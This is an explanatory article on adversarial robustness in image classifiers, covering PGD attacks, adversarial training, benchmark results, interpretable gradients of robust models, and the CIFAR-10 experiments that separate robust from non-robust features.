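# Why adversarially robust image classifiers learn different features from standard ones

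## Background: adversarial examples, adversarial training and input gradients

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets these weights using labelled examples. A standard model is a classifier trained only to be accurate on unaltered images. It can score very well on new images and still give a wrong answer after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example.

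The main defense against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered. A classifier that keeps much of its accuracy under attack is called robust. Robust models also rely on visibly different image features than standard models do, and the pixel changes that most affect their output look meaningful to people. Researchers disagree about why.

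### From pixels to class scores

A colour image reaches the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Images in CIFAR-10, a research dataset with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each one is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the other dataset relevant here, has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function, and hands on a new list, its activations. The final step is usually just a weighted sum. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations of the penultimate layer on image $x$, the score for class $c$ is

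$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ is a list of weights for that class and $b_c$ a constant. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The penultimate layer therefore holds the network's last description of the image, and any evidence that distinguishes a cat from a truck has to be present there in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. That description can be quite short. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of ResNet-18, a common ImageNet network that reads 1,000 class scores from 512 activations.

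The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures a network's error on an image $x$. It is large when the network, with weights $\theta$, gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. Standard training computes how the loss would change with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. One can instead hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which contains, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Some authors differentiate a class score instead of the loss. Either gradient has the same shape as the image, so one can display it as a picture.

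### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example for an image $x$ is a second image $x' = x + \delta$ that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and changes the network's prediction, although a person would still give it the original class. An attack is targeted if it is meant to produce a particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only for a specified measure of distance, and two measures are used most often.

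The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This allows an attacker to change every value by about 2.3 brightness steps, or a single value by half its range. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an l2 norm of about 1.74.

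Such small changes can matter because their effects add up. For a small $\delta$, the change in loss is roughly $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$, the sum over all pixel values of gradient times change. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker maximises this sum by moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. Every contribution then increases the loss, whereas the effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all 3,072 gradient entries had the same size, the typical total from random changes would be about 55 times smaller (the square root of 3,072). This explains why a network can classify an image correctly under random noise but fail under a chosen perturbation no larger than the noise. It does not explain why a standard model's gradient points in the direction it does.

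### Projected gradient descent

The one-step attack just described is the fast gradient sign method. Its approximation gets worse as the image moves, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an l-infinity budget, one step is

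$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ stands for projection, which returns the image to the allowed budget around the original.

If a pixel value was 100 in the original image, on the scale from 0 to 255, and the budget is 8, the allowed range is 92 to 108. Stevinson and colleagues set the step size $\alpha$ to a quarter of the budget, here 2. If the value is 107 after several steps and the gradient there is positive, the next step takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. If the gradient were negative, the step would take the value to 105, and the projection would not change it. The attack does this for every pixel value at once. With an l2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its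 length exceeds $\varepsilon$.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

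### Adversarial training

Standard training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image by the worst version of it within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand it. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD on every image, then updates the weights as in ordinary training, using the perturbed images with their original labels. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network must be considerably larger to train robustly than to classify unaltered images accurately.

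All these attacks take a lot of computation. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, put the added computation at often five to ten times that of ordinary training. Large-scale training therefore tends to use only a few PGD steps. For instance, the ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD at an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

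### How robust the best classifiers are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack inflates it, so comparisons need a common attack. The usual one is AutoAttack, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes as a combination of four attacks: two versions of PGD with different losses, a targeted attack called FAB, and Square, which uses no gradients. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its 2020 edition shows why a common test was needed: four of the proposed defences on its CIFAR-10 list kept less than 2% accuracy at l-infinity 8/255. A standard model on the same list classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under attack at both that budget and l2 0.5.

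*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of all 186 robust models on the leaderboard. The most robust entry in each category scored as follows.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
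| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy in their own tests in 2017, and 44.04% under AutoAttack on the 2020 leaderboard. Robust accuracy has risen since then, though the newest model in the table's source dates from 2024 and the leaderboard doesn't include every result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% l-infinity robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a version of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions and can then classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet labels. Under l-infinity attacks of size 4/255, the accuracy of an ordinary CLIP model fell from 76.6% to 0%, while that of their version fell from 74.8% to 60.0%.

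Robust models are usually less accurate than standard ones on unaltered images. When Bunzel compared robust models with standard ones of the same or a closely related architecture, the average gap ranged from 3.5 percentage points (CIFAR-10, l2) to 17.5 points (CIFAR-100). These gaps are approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture, as nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

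One should also not expect robust accuracy to reach 100% at these budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that its best model misclassified under AutoAttack and showed them, before and after the attack, to a small group of people and to the language model GPT-4. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, and the study classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid test cases. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and some are hard to recognise even before an attack, but perturbations made against the strongest robust models do sometimes damage the image for people too. Calling these perturbations "a change that people cannot see" is therefore a simplification, though it remains a fair description of those that defeat a standard model.

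### Two meanings of "feature"

In everyday speech, a feature of an image is something you can point to, such as a tail or a wheel. Researchers use the word in two more precise senses, and several disputes about robust models depend on which sense an author means.

One meaning of "feature" is a pattern in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an image and returns a number. A score for how furry an image looks is a feature, and so is a measure of a faint texture that no person would notice but that is more common in pictures of frogs. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation holds under the worst perturbation within the budget. Both properties depend on the images, the labels and the budget, so a feature can have them even if no network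 exists.

The other is a direction inside a network. Stevinson and colleagues treat a layer's activations as approximately a sum,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j,$$

in which each $v_j$ is a fixed direction that stands for some concept and $a_j(x)$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the image. A feature in this sense belongs to one trained network. Another network with the same accuracy on the same data could arrange its directions differently.

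The two senses of "feature" overlap in the penultimate layer. Any direction there defines a function of the image (the projection of the activations onto that direction), and Ilyas and colleagues identify the features that a deep classifier uses with its penultimate activations. But a feature can be robust in one sense and fragile in the other. Suppose the outline of a wheel is a robust pattern, meaning that no perturbation within the budget can erase it from the image. A network might still represent "wheel" by a direction that overlaps with the direction for some faint texture. A small change to the texture would then change the activation along the wheel direction, even though the wheel itself had hardly changed. The wheel pattern is still robust in the data sense, and the fragility comes from how this network represents it. Someone who measures only the network's output would see a fragile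 feature whether the fragility came from the pattern or from its representation.

### Two facts and the rival explanations

Two facts need explaining. The first is that standard models fail under changes people cannot see, with accuracy falling as low as 0% on CIFAR-10. The second is that people can interpret the input gradients of robust models. Displayed as a picture, a standard model's gradient usually resembles noise, while a robust model's tends to highlight the object. Researchers have used the name "perceptually aligned gradients" both for this and for the related finding that one can generate crude images by following a robust model's gradient (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*).

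The gradients are the more surprising of the two because nothing in the min-max objective specifies what a gradient should look like. Human perception influences training only through the labels and the choice of perturbation budget, which Mądry and colleagues meant to capture visual similarity between images.

Researchers present some of the main explanations as partial. Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial vulnerability can have sources other than the one they identify, and Stevinson and colleagues present their explanation as a complement to existing ones.

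- Image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse, and standard models learn them while adversarial training discourages their use.
- At least some adversarial examples are bugs, in that they exploit quirks of one trained network and correspond to no useful pattern in the data.
- Standard training leaves small, dense mixtures of many patterns in a network's weights, and adversarial training removes them.
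- Networks store more features than a layer has dimensions (superposition), so the directions overlap and a perturbation aimed at one feature disturbs others.
- Natural images occupy a small region of pixel space, the data manifold, and robust models respond mainly to changes that stay near it, which makes their gradients look like parts of images.

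## What robust classifiers show: recognisable gradients and generated images

Recognisable gradients began as a side finding. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and they built a small, exactly solvable model of the trade-off. They then compared which parts of an image standard and robust networks respond to. They credit Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez with finding earlier, on simpler images of digits and characters, that penalising a classifier's input gradients during training made those gradients easier for people to interpret.

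### Gradients and large perturbations

Tsipras and colleagues trained a standard network and robust networks for both norms on each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into broad animal groups such as "dog" and "fish". On CIFAR-10, the robust networks, trained with budgets of 4/255 (l-infinity) and 0.314 (l2), classified 86.54% and 88.38% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 92.20% for the standard network.

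They then displayed the input gradients of test images as pictures. For colour images, they clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the rest to the displayable range. They did no smoothing or other processing. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise. The robust networks' gradients highlighted edges and other parts of the object that a person would consider relevant, and the same held for ten randomly chosen images per dataset. They compared the gradients by eye and called these experiments "only exploratory".

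They also ran PGD with a far larger budget than in training. Starting from a test image, the attack searched for the image with the highest loss within an l2 distance of 4.7 on CIFAR-10 or 40 on Restricted ImageNet, about 15 and 40 times the training budgets. With a standard network, the result looked like the original image with added noise. Attacking a robust network produced visible characteristics of another class, and people could often mistake the image for a member of that class. The attack was untargeted, so nobody had chosen the class in advance. Blending the original with the final image gave plausible intermediate images.

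This second result is also some evidence that the robustness is real. Some earlier defences had seemed to work only because their gradients were useless to an attacker. If following the gradient gradually turns one animal into another, the gradient is informative, so the network probably resists small attacks for some other reason.

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that robust networks resemble human vision because adversarial training makes them insensitive to changes that people also ignore. This doesn't explain why the changes that do affect a robust network's output look like parts of animals.

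### Inverting a representation

Gradients of the loss concern only the final output. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked one step earlier, at the penultimate activations, which they call the representation $R(x)$. They took a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$, then altered the source until its representation matched the target's:

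$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2.$$

This objective does not require $x_1'$ to look like $x_2$. The search took 10,000 gradient steps and could move the image up to an l2 distance of 1,000. This is no limit in practice, since an all-black and an all-white image of 224 by 224 pixels are about 388 apart.

With a standard network, the search matched the target's penultimate activations almost exactly while the picture still looked like the source. With a robust network, the picture resembled the target in its main features, though not in every detail. This resemblance also appeared when the search started from random noise, and when the target belonged to a class absent from the training data.

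Both networks were ResNet-50s, and the robust one was trained against perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 3. On Restricted ImageNet, the standard network classified 98.01% of unaltered images correctly and 4.74% of images attacked with perturbations up to that size. The robust network classified 92.39% and 81.91% correctly.

Robust training affects the representation well beyond the perturbation size it directly controls. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the search with a cap on the distance from the source image. For the standard network, a small cap still allowed a close match to the target's representation. For the robust network, the mismatch stayed large until the cap was much greater than 3, even though training enforced stability only up to 3. That stability alone would explain a mismatch only for caps up to 3. Even under tight caps, some features of the target appeared in the altered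 image.

In a related experiment, Engstrom and colleagues maximised a single coordinate of the representation, $R(x_0 + \delta)_i$, from various starting images. In the robust network, a given coordinate produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes, from each start. Stopping the search early added stripes to an animal without destroying the rest of the picture. The pattern also appeared in the test images on which the coordinate was naturally highest, which is a valuable check because the search had no part in making those photographs. In the standard network, the same maximisation mostly gave images that looked meaningless or close to the starting point.

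### Generating images from class scores

If gradient steps on a robust classifier add the features of a class, they should be able to build an image of that class almost from scratch. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did this by solving

$$x = \arg\min_{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y),$$

where $y$ is the desired class and $x_0$ a random starting image, or seed. This is a targeted attack with a large budget. To obtain seeds, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixels of each class's training images and drew samples from it. On ImageNet they then took 60 PGD steps within a distance of 40, using a classifier trained at a budget of 3.

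They measured quality with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier assigns each generated image to a class with high confidence and the classes vary across the set. They compared the results with those of BigGAN, a leading network of the time built specifically to generate images.

| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
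| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| Robust classifier (Santurkar and colleagues) | 7.5 | 259.0 |

The robust classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet images correctly, and its apparent win on the ImageNet Inception Score may partly reflect something other than realism. Santurkar and colleagues noted that their samples are in effect adversarial examples, which often work against networks other than the one they were made for. This effect, called transfer, may have raised the score because a second classifier is used to compute it. BigGAN did better on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a network's activations on generated and real images. It scored 7.4 and the robust classifier 36.0, where lower is better. The ImageNet samples also differed in resolution, which affects the Inception Score. BigGAN's score falls to 166.5 at 128 by 128 pixels.

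In-painting, the task of filling in a missing region, needed only one more term. Santurkar and colleagues replaced a patch of an image with the average colour and solved

$$x_I = \arg\min_{x'} L(x', y) + \lambda \|(x - x') \odot (1 - m)\|_2.$$

Here $x$ is the damaged image and $m$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The first term rewards features of the correct class, the second penalises changes outside the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Many reconstructions resembled the originals. Some differed but were plausible, and others were plainly wrong. The paper gives no score for in-painting. For the related task of enlarging low-resolution images, it reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53, barely above the 21.30 of bicubic interpolation, although the classifier's images looked sharper in the regions relevant to the class.

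An l-infinity-robust classifier trained only to separate horses from zebras did not generate believable horses, and it appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. A background can remain predictive under every allowed perturbation, so adversarial training does not guarantee that a network relies on the object itself.

### Transfer learning

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on a large source dataset, usually ImageNet, for a different task. It is unrelated to the transfer of adversarial examples, and it tests a representation without anyone having to judge a picture. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared standard and robust ImageNet models on 12 other classification datasets. They used four architectures from the ResNet family and l2 training budgets from 0.01 to 5.

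In the fixed-feature version, they froze the network's weights and trained only a new final layer on the penultimate activations. In the full-network version, they started from the trained weights and updated all of them. Choosing the best of many budgets could have favoured the robust models by luck, so they chose the budget with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, averaging over ten runs.

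| Target dataset | Standard, fixed-feature | Robust, fixed-feature | Standard, full-network | Robust, full-network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

With fixed features, the robust models had the higher average accuracy on all 12 datasets, though by less than 0.25 percentage points on three. With full-network training, they were clearly better on eight, with no significant difference on the other four. They achieved this despite being less accurate on ImageNet, the source dataset. A ResNet-50 trained at l-infinity 8/255 classified 54.53% of ImageNet images correctly, against 75.80% for the standard version, but its fixed features gave 93.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10,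 against 78.16% for the standard model's.

Earlier work found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better. Salman and colleagues proposed that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer separately. To support this, they trained six more architectures at a fixed budget of 3, and the ones with higher ImageNet accuracy again did better on CIFAR-10 ($R^2 = 0.97$).

The benefit depends heavily on the target dataset. Outside the two CIFAR datasets, the average fixed-feature gain was about 2.7 percentage points. The best training budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for the rest, where the best robust models were close to standard ones. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution explained the difference. Enlarging a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels spreads each original pixel over 49 new ones, which increases the l2 distance between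 classes and leaves no finer detail. When they shrank every dataset to 32 by 32 and enlarged it again, the relation between budget and accuracy looked almost the same for all of them as it had for CIFAR.

The largest gains may therefore show mainly that standard features work poorly on images lacking fine detail. That would still be a real difference between the two kinds of features, but it would not show that robust features are better in general. Salman and colleagues considered the reason for the improvement an open problem. They also noted that an earlier study by Ali Shafahi and colleagues had instead found that starting from standard models gave higher accuracy on the new task.

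### Why pictures are weak evidence

A gradient shows how the output would change if the image changed slightly, not what produced the output. Suppose a "truck" score includes the term $\min(s, 1)$, where $s$ measures the evidence for wheels. In a photograph with obvious wheels, $s$ might be 3. The term then contributes its maximum of 1, but its gradient is zero because slightly more or less evidence for wheels would not change it. The gradient picture would show no sign of the wheels even though the classifier had relied on them.

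A viewer who sees a dog's outline in a gradient has good reason to think that the outline affects the classifier's output. But the same gradient may contain patterns that matter just as much and that nobody can name, and the viewer will tend to overlook them.

Part of what appears in images made by optimisation can also come from the procedure. Santurkar and colleagues' seeds, for example, already contain the typical colours and coarse layout of the class. Researchers who visualise standard networks usually add regularisers, which are extra terms or random transformations that steer the search towards natural-looking images. Engstrom and colleagues objected that regularisers make it hard to tell what the model itself contributes. Their own inversions used no regularisers, so the contrast they found between standard and robust networks reflects the networks.

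Standard networks may contain considerable information about how objects look, even though the pictures generated from them are noisy. Fort and Whitaker (2025) gave evidence for this in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* by generating recognisable images from ordinary CLIP models, which had no adversarial training and no training in image generation. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Fort and Whitaker adjusted an image until its embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as that of a caption, such as one describing a volcanic eruption in Iceland.

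Their main change was to the way the image is written down. Instead of optimising the pixels directly, they expressed the image as a sum of components at many resolutions,

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big),$$

where $P_r$ is an image of $r$ by $r$ pixels, $r$ runs from 1 to 224, and the $\tanh$ keeps pixel values in range. They optimised all the components at once. A single value in a coarse component controls many pixels, so its gradient is a sum over all of them. Fine, noise-like patterns largely cancel in that sum, while broad changes add up, so the search moves faster towards large-scale structure. Fort and Whitaker also averaged gradients over three CLIP models and over randomly shifted, noisy copies of the image. They took 100 steps.

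They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Plain pixel optimisation gave the familiar adversarial patterns. Adding the shifts, noise and multiple models brought some structure, but only the full method gave a coherent picture. The same set of CLIP models produced either noise or a recognisable scene, depending on the search method. A noisy result is therefore poor evidence that a standard network lacks recognisable features. It shows that gradient ascent finds other ways of raising the score more easily.

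Engstrom and colleagues' objection to regularisers applies here too, since the multi-resolution form favours images with natural statistics. But a preference for coarse structure provides no information about what a volcano looks like, so the content specific to the caption must come from CLIP. CLIP learns from captions, which may give it richer visual information than the ImageNet labels used in the earlier experiments. Fort and Whitaker show only example images, without an Inception Score or Fréchet distance, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. They also did not apply the method to standard and robust versions of the same classifier, which would show how much adversarial training still adds when the search already favours natural-looking images.

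## The CIFAR-10 experiments that separated robust from non-robust features

A standard network's input gradients look like noise to people. Ilyas and colleagues argued that this apparent noise contains patterns that help classify new images, and that adversarial perturbations work by reversing these patterns.

To test this, the paper used the ordinary training procedure to train new networks on each of four altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, then measured their accuracy on the unaltered test set. The paper also solves a Gaussian classification problem by hand, but its main evidence comes from these four datasets.

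### Useful features and robustly useful features

The definitions assume two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and extend easily to more. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is also $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives an attacker who picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

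$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the infimum is effectively a minimum. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Under attack, its average correlation with the label is negative, so it becomes evidence for the wrong class.

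For a linear feature $f(x) = a \cdot x + c$, the worst perturbation of l2 length $\varepsilon$ lowers $y f(x)$ by $\varepsilon \|a\|$. Because $f$ has variance 1, $\|a\|$ equals $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the images along the direction of $a$. A feature with usefulness $\rho$ therefore has an average correlation of $\rho - \varepsilon/\sigma$ under attack.

Suppose two features are equally predictive on unaltered images, both with $\rho = 0.3$, and the perturbation budget is 0.5. If the images vary a lot along the first feature's direction ($\sigma = 5$), its correlation with the label only falls to 0.2, but if they vary less along the second's ($\sigma = 1$), its correlation falls to −0.2.

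### Why accuracy alone does not separate them

Consider a classifier that adds up features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, then predicts the sign of the total. The simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y \Big(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_f w_f\, \mathbb{E}[y f(x)].$$

Each feature affects this loss only through its usefulness, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$. The two linear features above contribute equally, regardless of whether people can see them. Losses used in practice are more complicated, but they are also computed on unaltered images and have no term for the possible effects of a perturbation.

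Adversarial training computes the loss on the worst perturbed version of each image. For a classifier that uses only one of the two features, with weight 1 and $b = 0$, the standard loss is −0.3 with either feature. The adversarial loss is −0.2 with the robust feature and +0.2 with the non-robust one. Setting the non-robust feature's weight to 0 would give a loss of 0, so adversarial training reduces that weight even though the feature helps on unaltered images.

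This explanation applies to real classifiers only if image datasets contain useful non-robust features and standard networks learn them.

### Filtering images through a robust or a standard network

Nobody can delete features from a photograph by hand, since most of them have no name. To build the robust training set, Ilyas and colleagues instead used a trained network as a filter, keeping what the network responds to and scrambling the rest.

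1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5. Call its penultimate activations $g(x)$.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, draw another training image $x'$ at random, whatever its class.
3. Starting from $x'$, adjust the pixels to bring the activations close to those of $x$, by minimising $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$ over 1,000 gradient steps.
4. Put the resulting image $x_r$ into the new dataset with the label $y$.

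The search starts from a random image $x'$ chosen independently of the label $y$, so features that the robust network does not use should no longer predict $y$ in the resulting images. For example, if $x$ is a truck and $x'$ is a bird, the search adds the features the network uses to recognise the truck, and the other features should stay roughly as they were in the bird. This assumes that the search does not change features it isn't optimising, which is hard to verify.

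The non-robust training set comes from the same procedure, but with a standard network in step 1. As in the inversion experiments, matching a standard network's activations hardly changes what a person sees, so the images mostly still look like $x'$. A typical image looks like a bird but is labelled "truck".

Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way, without attacks. The table gives results on the original CIFAR-10 test set, with attacks under the l2 norm.

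| Training method and data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy from 0% to 21.85% at the larger perturbation budget. This is hard to explain if vulnerability comes entirely from the architecture or the optimiser, because neither had changed. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used as a filter, so the images probably did not merely encode the first network's weights.

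The robustness is only partial, though, and at a budget of 0.5 it is less than a third of what adversarial training achieves. Some of the shortfall is overfitting, since at the smaller budget the network kept about 77% accuracy on the filtered images it had trained on but 62% on new images filtered the same way. The rest comes from the difference between filtered and natural images, because accuracy fell further, to about 48%, on the original test set. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps or a different loss, lowered robust accuracy by no more than two points. Other researchers later re-tested the robust set and challenged this half of the result.

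Starting the search from random noise instead of a training image gave similar accuracy for the robust set (84.10%) and somewhat more robustness at 0.5 (29.40%). Accuracy for the non-robust set fell sharply to 45.60%, perhaps because its images no longer resembled photographs.

The 87.68% in the last row is already odd, since a person would call most of those training labels wrong. But the search could change the pixels by any amount, so it could have added visible traces of the target image. The other two datasets were made with a strict limit on those changes.

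### Random labels and permuted labels

For these datasets, Ilyas and colleagues began with a standard ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. For each training image $x$ they chose a target class $t$ and ran a targeted PGD attack with 100 steps:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x' - x\|_2 \le 0.5}{\arg\min}\; L(x', t).$$

They then discarded the true label and stored the image as an example of class $t$. In the random-label set, $t$ is equally likely to be any class. In the permuted-label set, $t = (y + 1) \bmod 10$, where $y$ is the true class, so each image gets the label of the next class in CIFAR-10's standard order. Dogs are labeled "frog", frogs are labeled "horse", and trucks, the last class, are labeled "airplane", the first.

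New networks were trained on these images, none of which had a reliable label. The table shows their accuracy on ordinary, correctly labeled test images. It also includes Restricted ImageNet, for which the budget was 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet column is harder to judge because its classes differ so much in size. The "dog" class alone merges 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes involved.

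### Following one relabelled image

The 43.7% is surprising because the labels in the permuted-label set look wrong to a person. For example, PGD changes a photograph of a dog by at most 0.5 in l2 distance, and the standard ResNet-50 then classifies it as a frog. The dataset labels the image "frog", although a person still sees a dog. All the other dogs in the training set go through the same process.

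A new network could fit this example in several ways. It could memorise the image, but then it would learn nothing about new images and score about 10% on the test set. Or it could learn that snouts and floppy ears mean "frog", which fits the training data very well because every dog there has that label. That rule would misclassify every dog in the ordinary test set. A network that relied only on such visible features would score close to 0%, worse than guessing.

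The new network can then learn only from what PGD added to the photograph of the dog. If PGD had exploited a quirk of the ResNet-50 unrelated to frogs, the new network would have learned a pattern that real frogs don't have, and it would do no better than chance on them. It can recognise an unaltered photograph of a frog only if real frogs contain something similar to what PGD added.

On an unaltered test image, the visible and faint features therefore point to different labels. In a photograph of a dog, for example, the new network has learned to associate the dog's shape with "frog". The faint patterns that naturally accompany dogs point to "dog", because the training images labelled "dog" were all photographs of deer to which PGD had added patterns of that kind.

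Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the network relied more on visible features or faint patterns by comparing its predictions on the test images with two sets of labels. The predictions matched the true labels on 43.7% of the images and the shifted labels, which the visible features support, on 16.2%. The network had therefore relied more on the faint patterns, even though the visible features would have fitted its training data.

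This result also closes a gap in the definitions. In a comment summarised in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Gabriel Goh pointed out that adding a useless, fragile quantity to a robust feature can produce a useful non-robust one. Such a "contaminated" feature meets the definition even though no faint pattern in it is predictive. But an attack would reverse only its useless part. In the permuted-label set, its robust part would still indicate the original class, so the new network would learn to associate that part with the wrong label and would not generalise as it did.

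Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images, to check for accidental tuning to the original test set. The random-label network scored 55% and the permuted-label network 44%.

### The control with a robust network, and transfer

If the new networks learn from non-robust features that PGD reverses, the experiment should fail when the attacked network has few such features. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both datasets using an adversarially trained network instead of the standard one. A perturbation of 0.5 usually doesn't change that network's prediction, so it adds little that predicts $t$.

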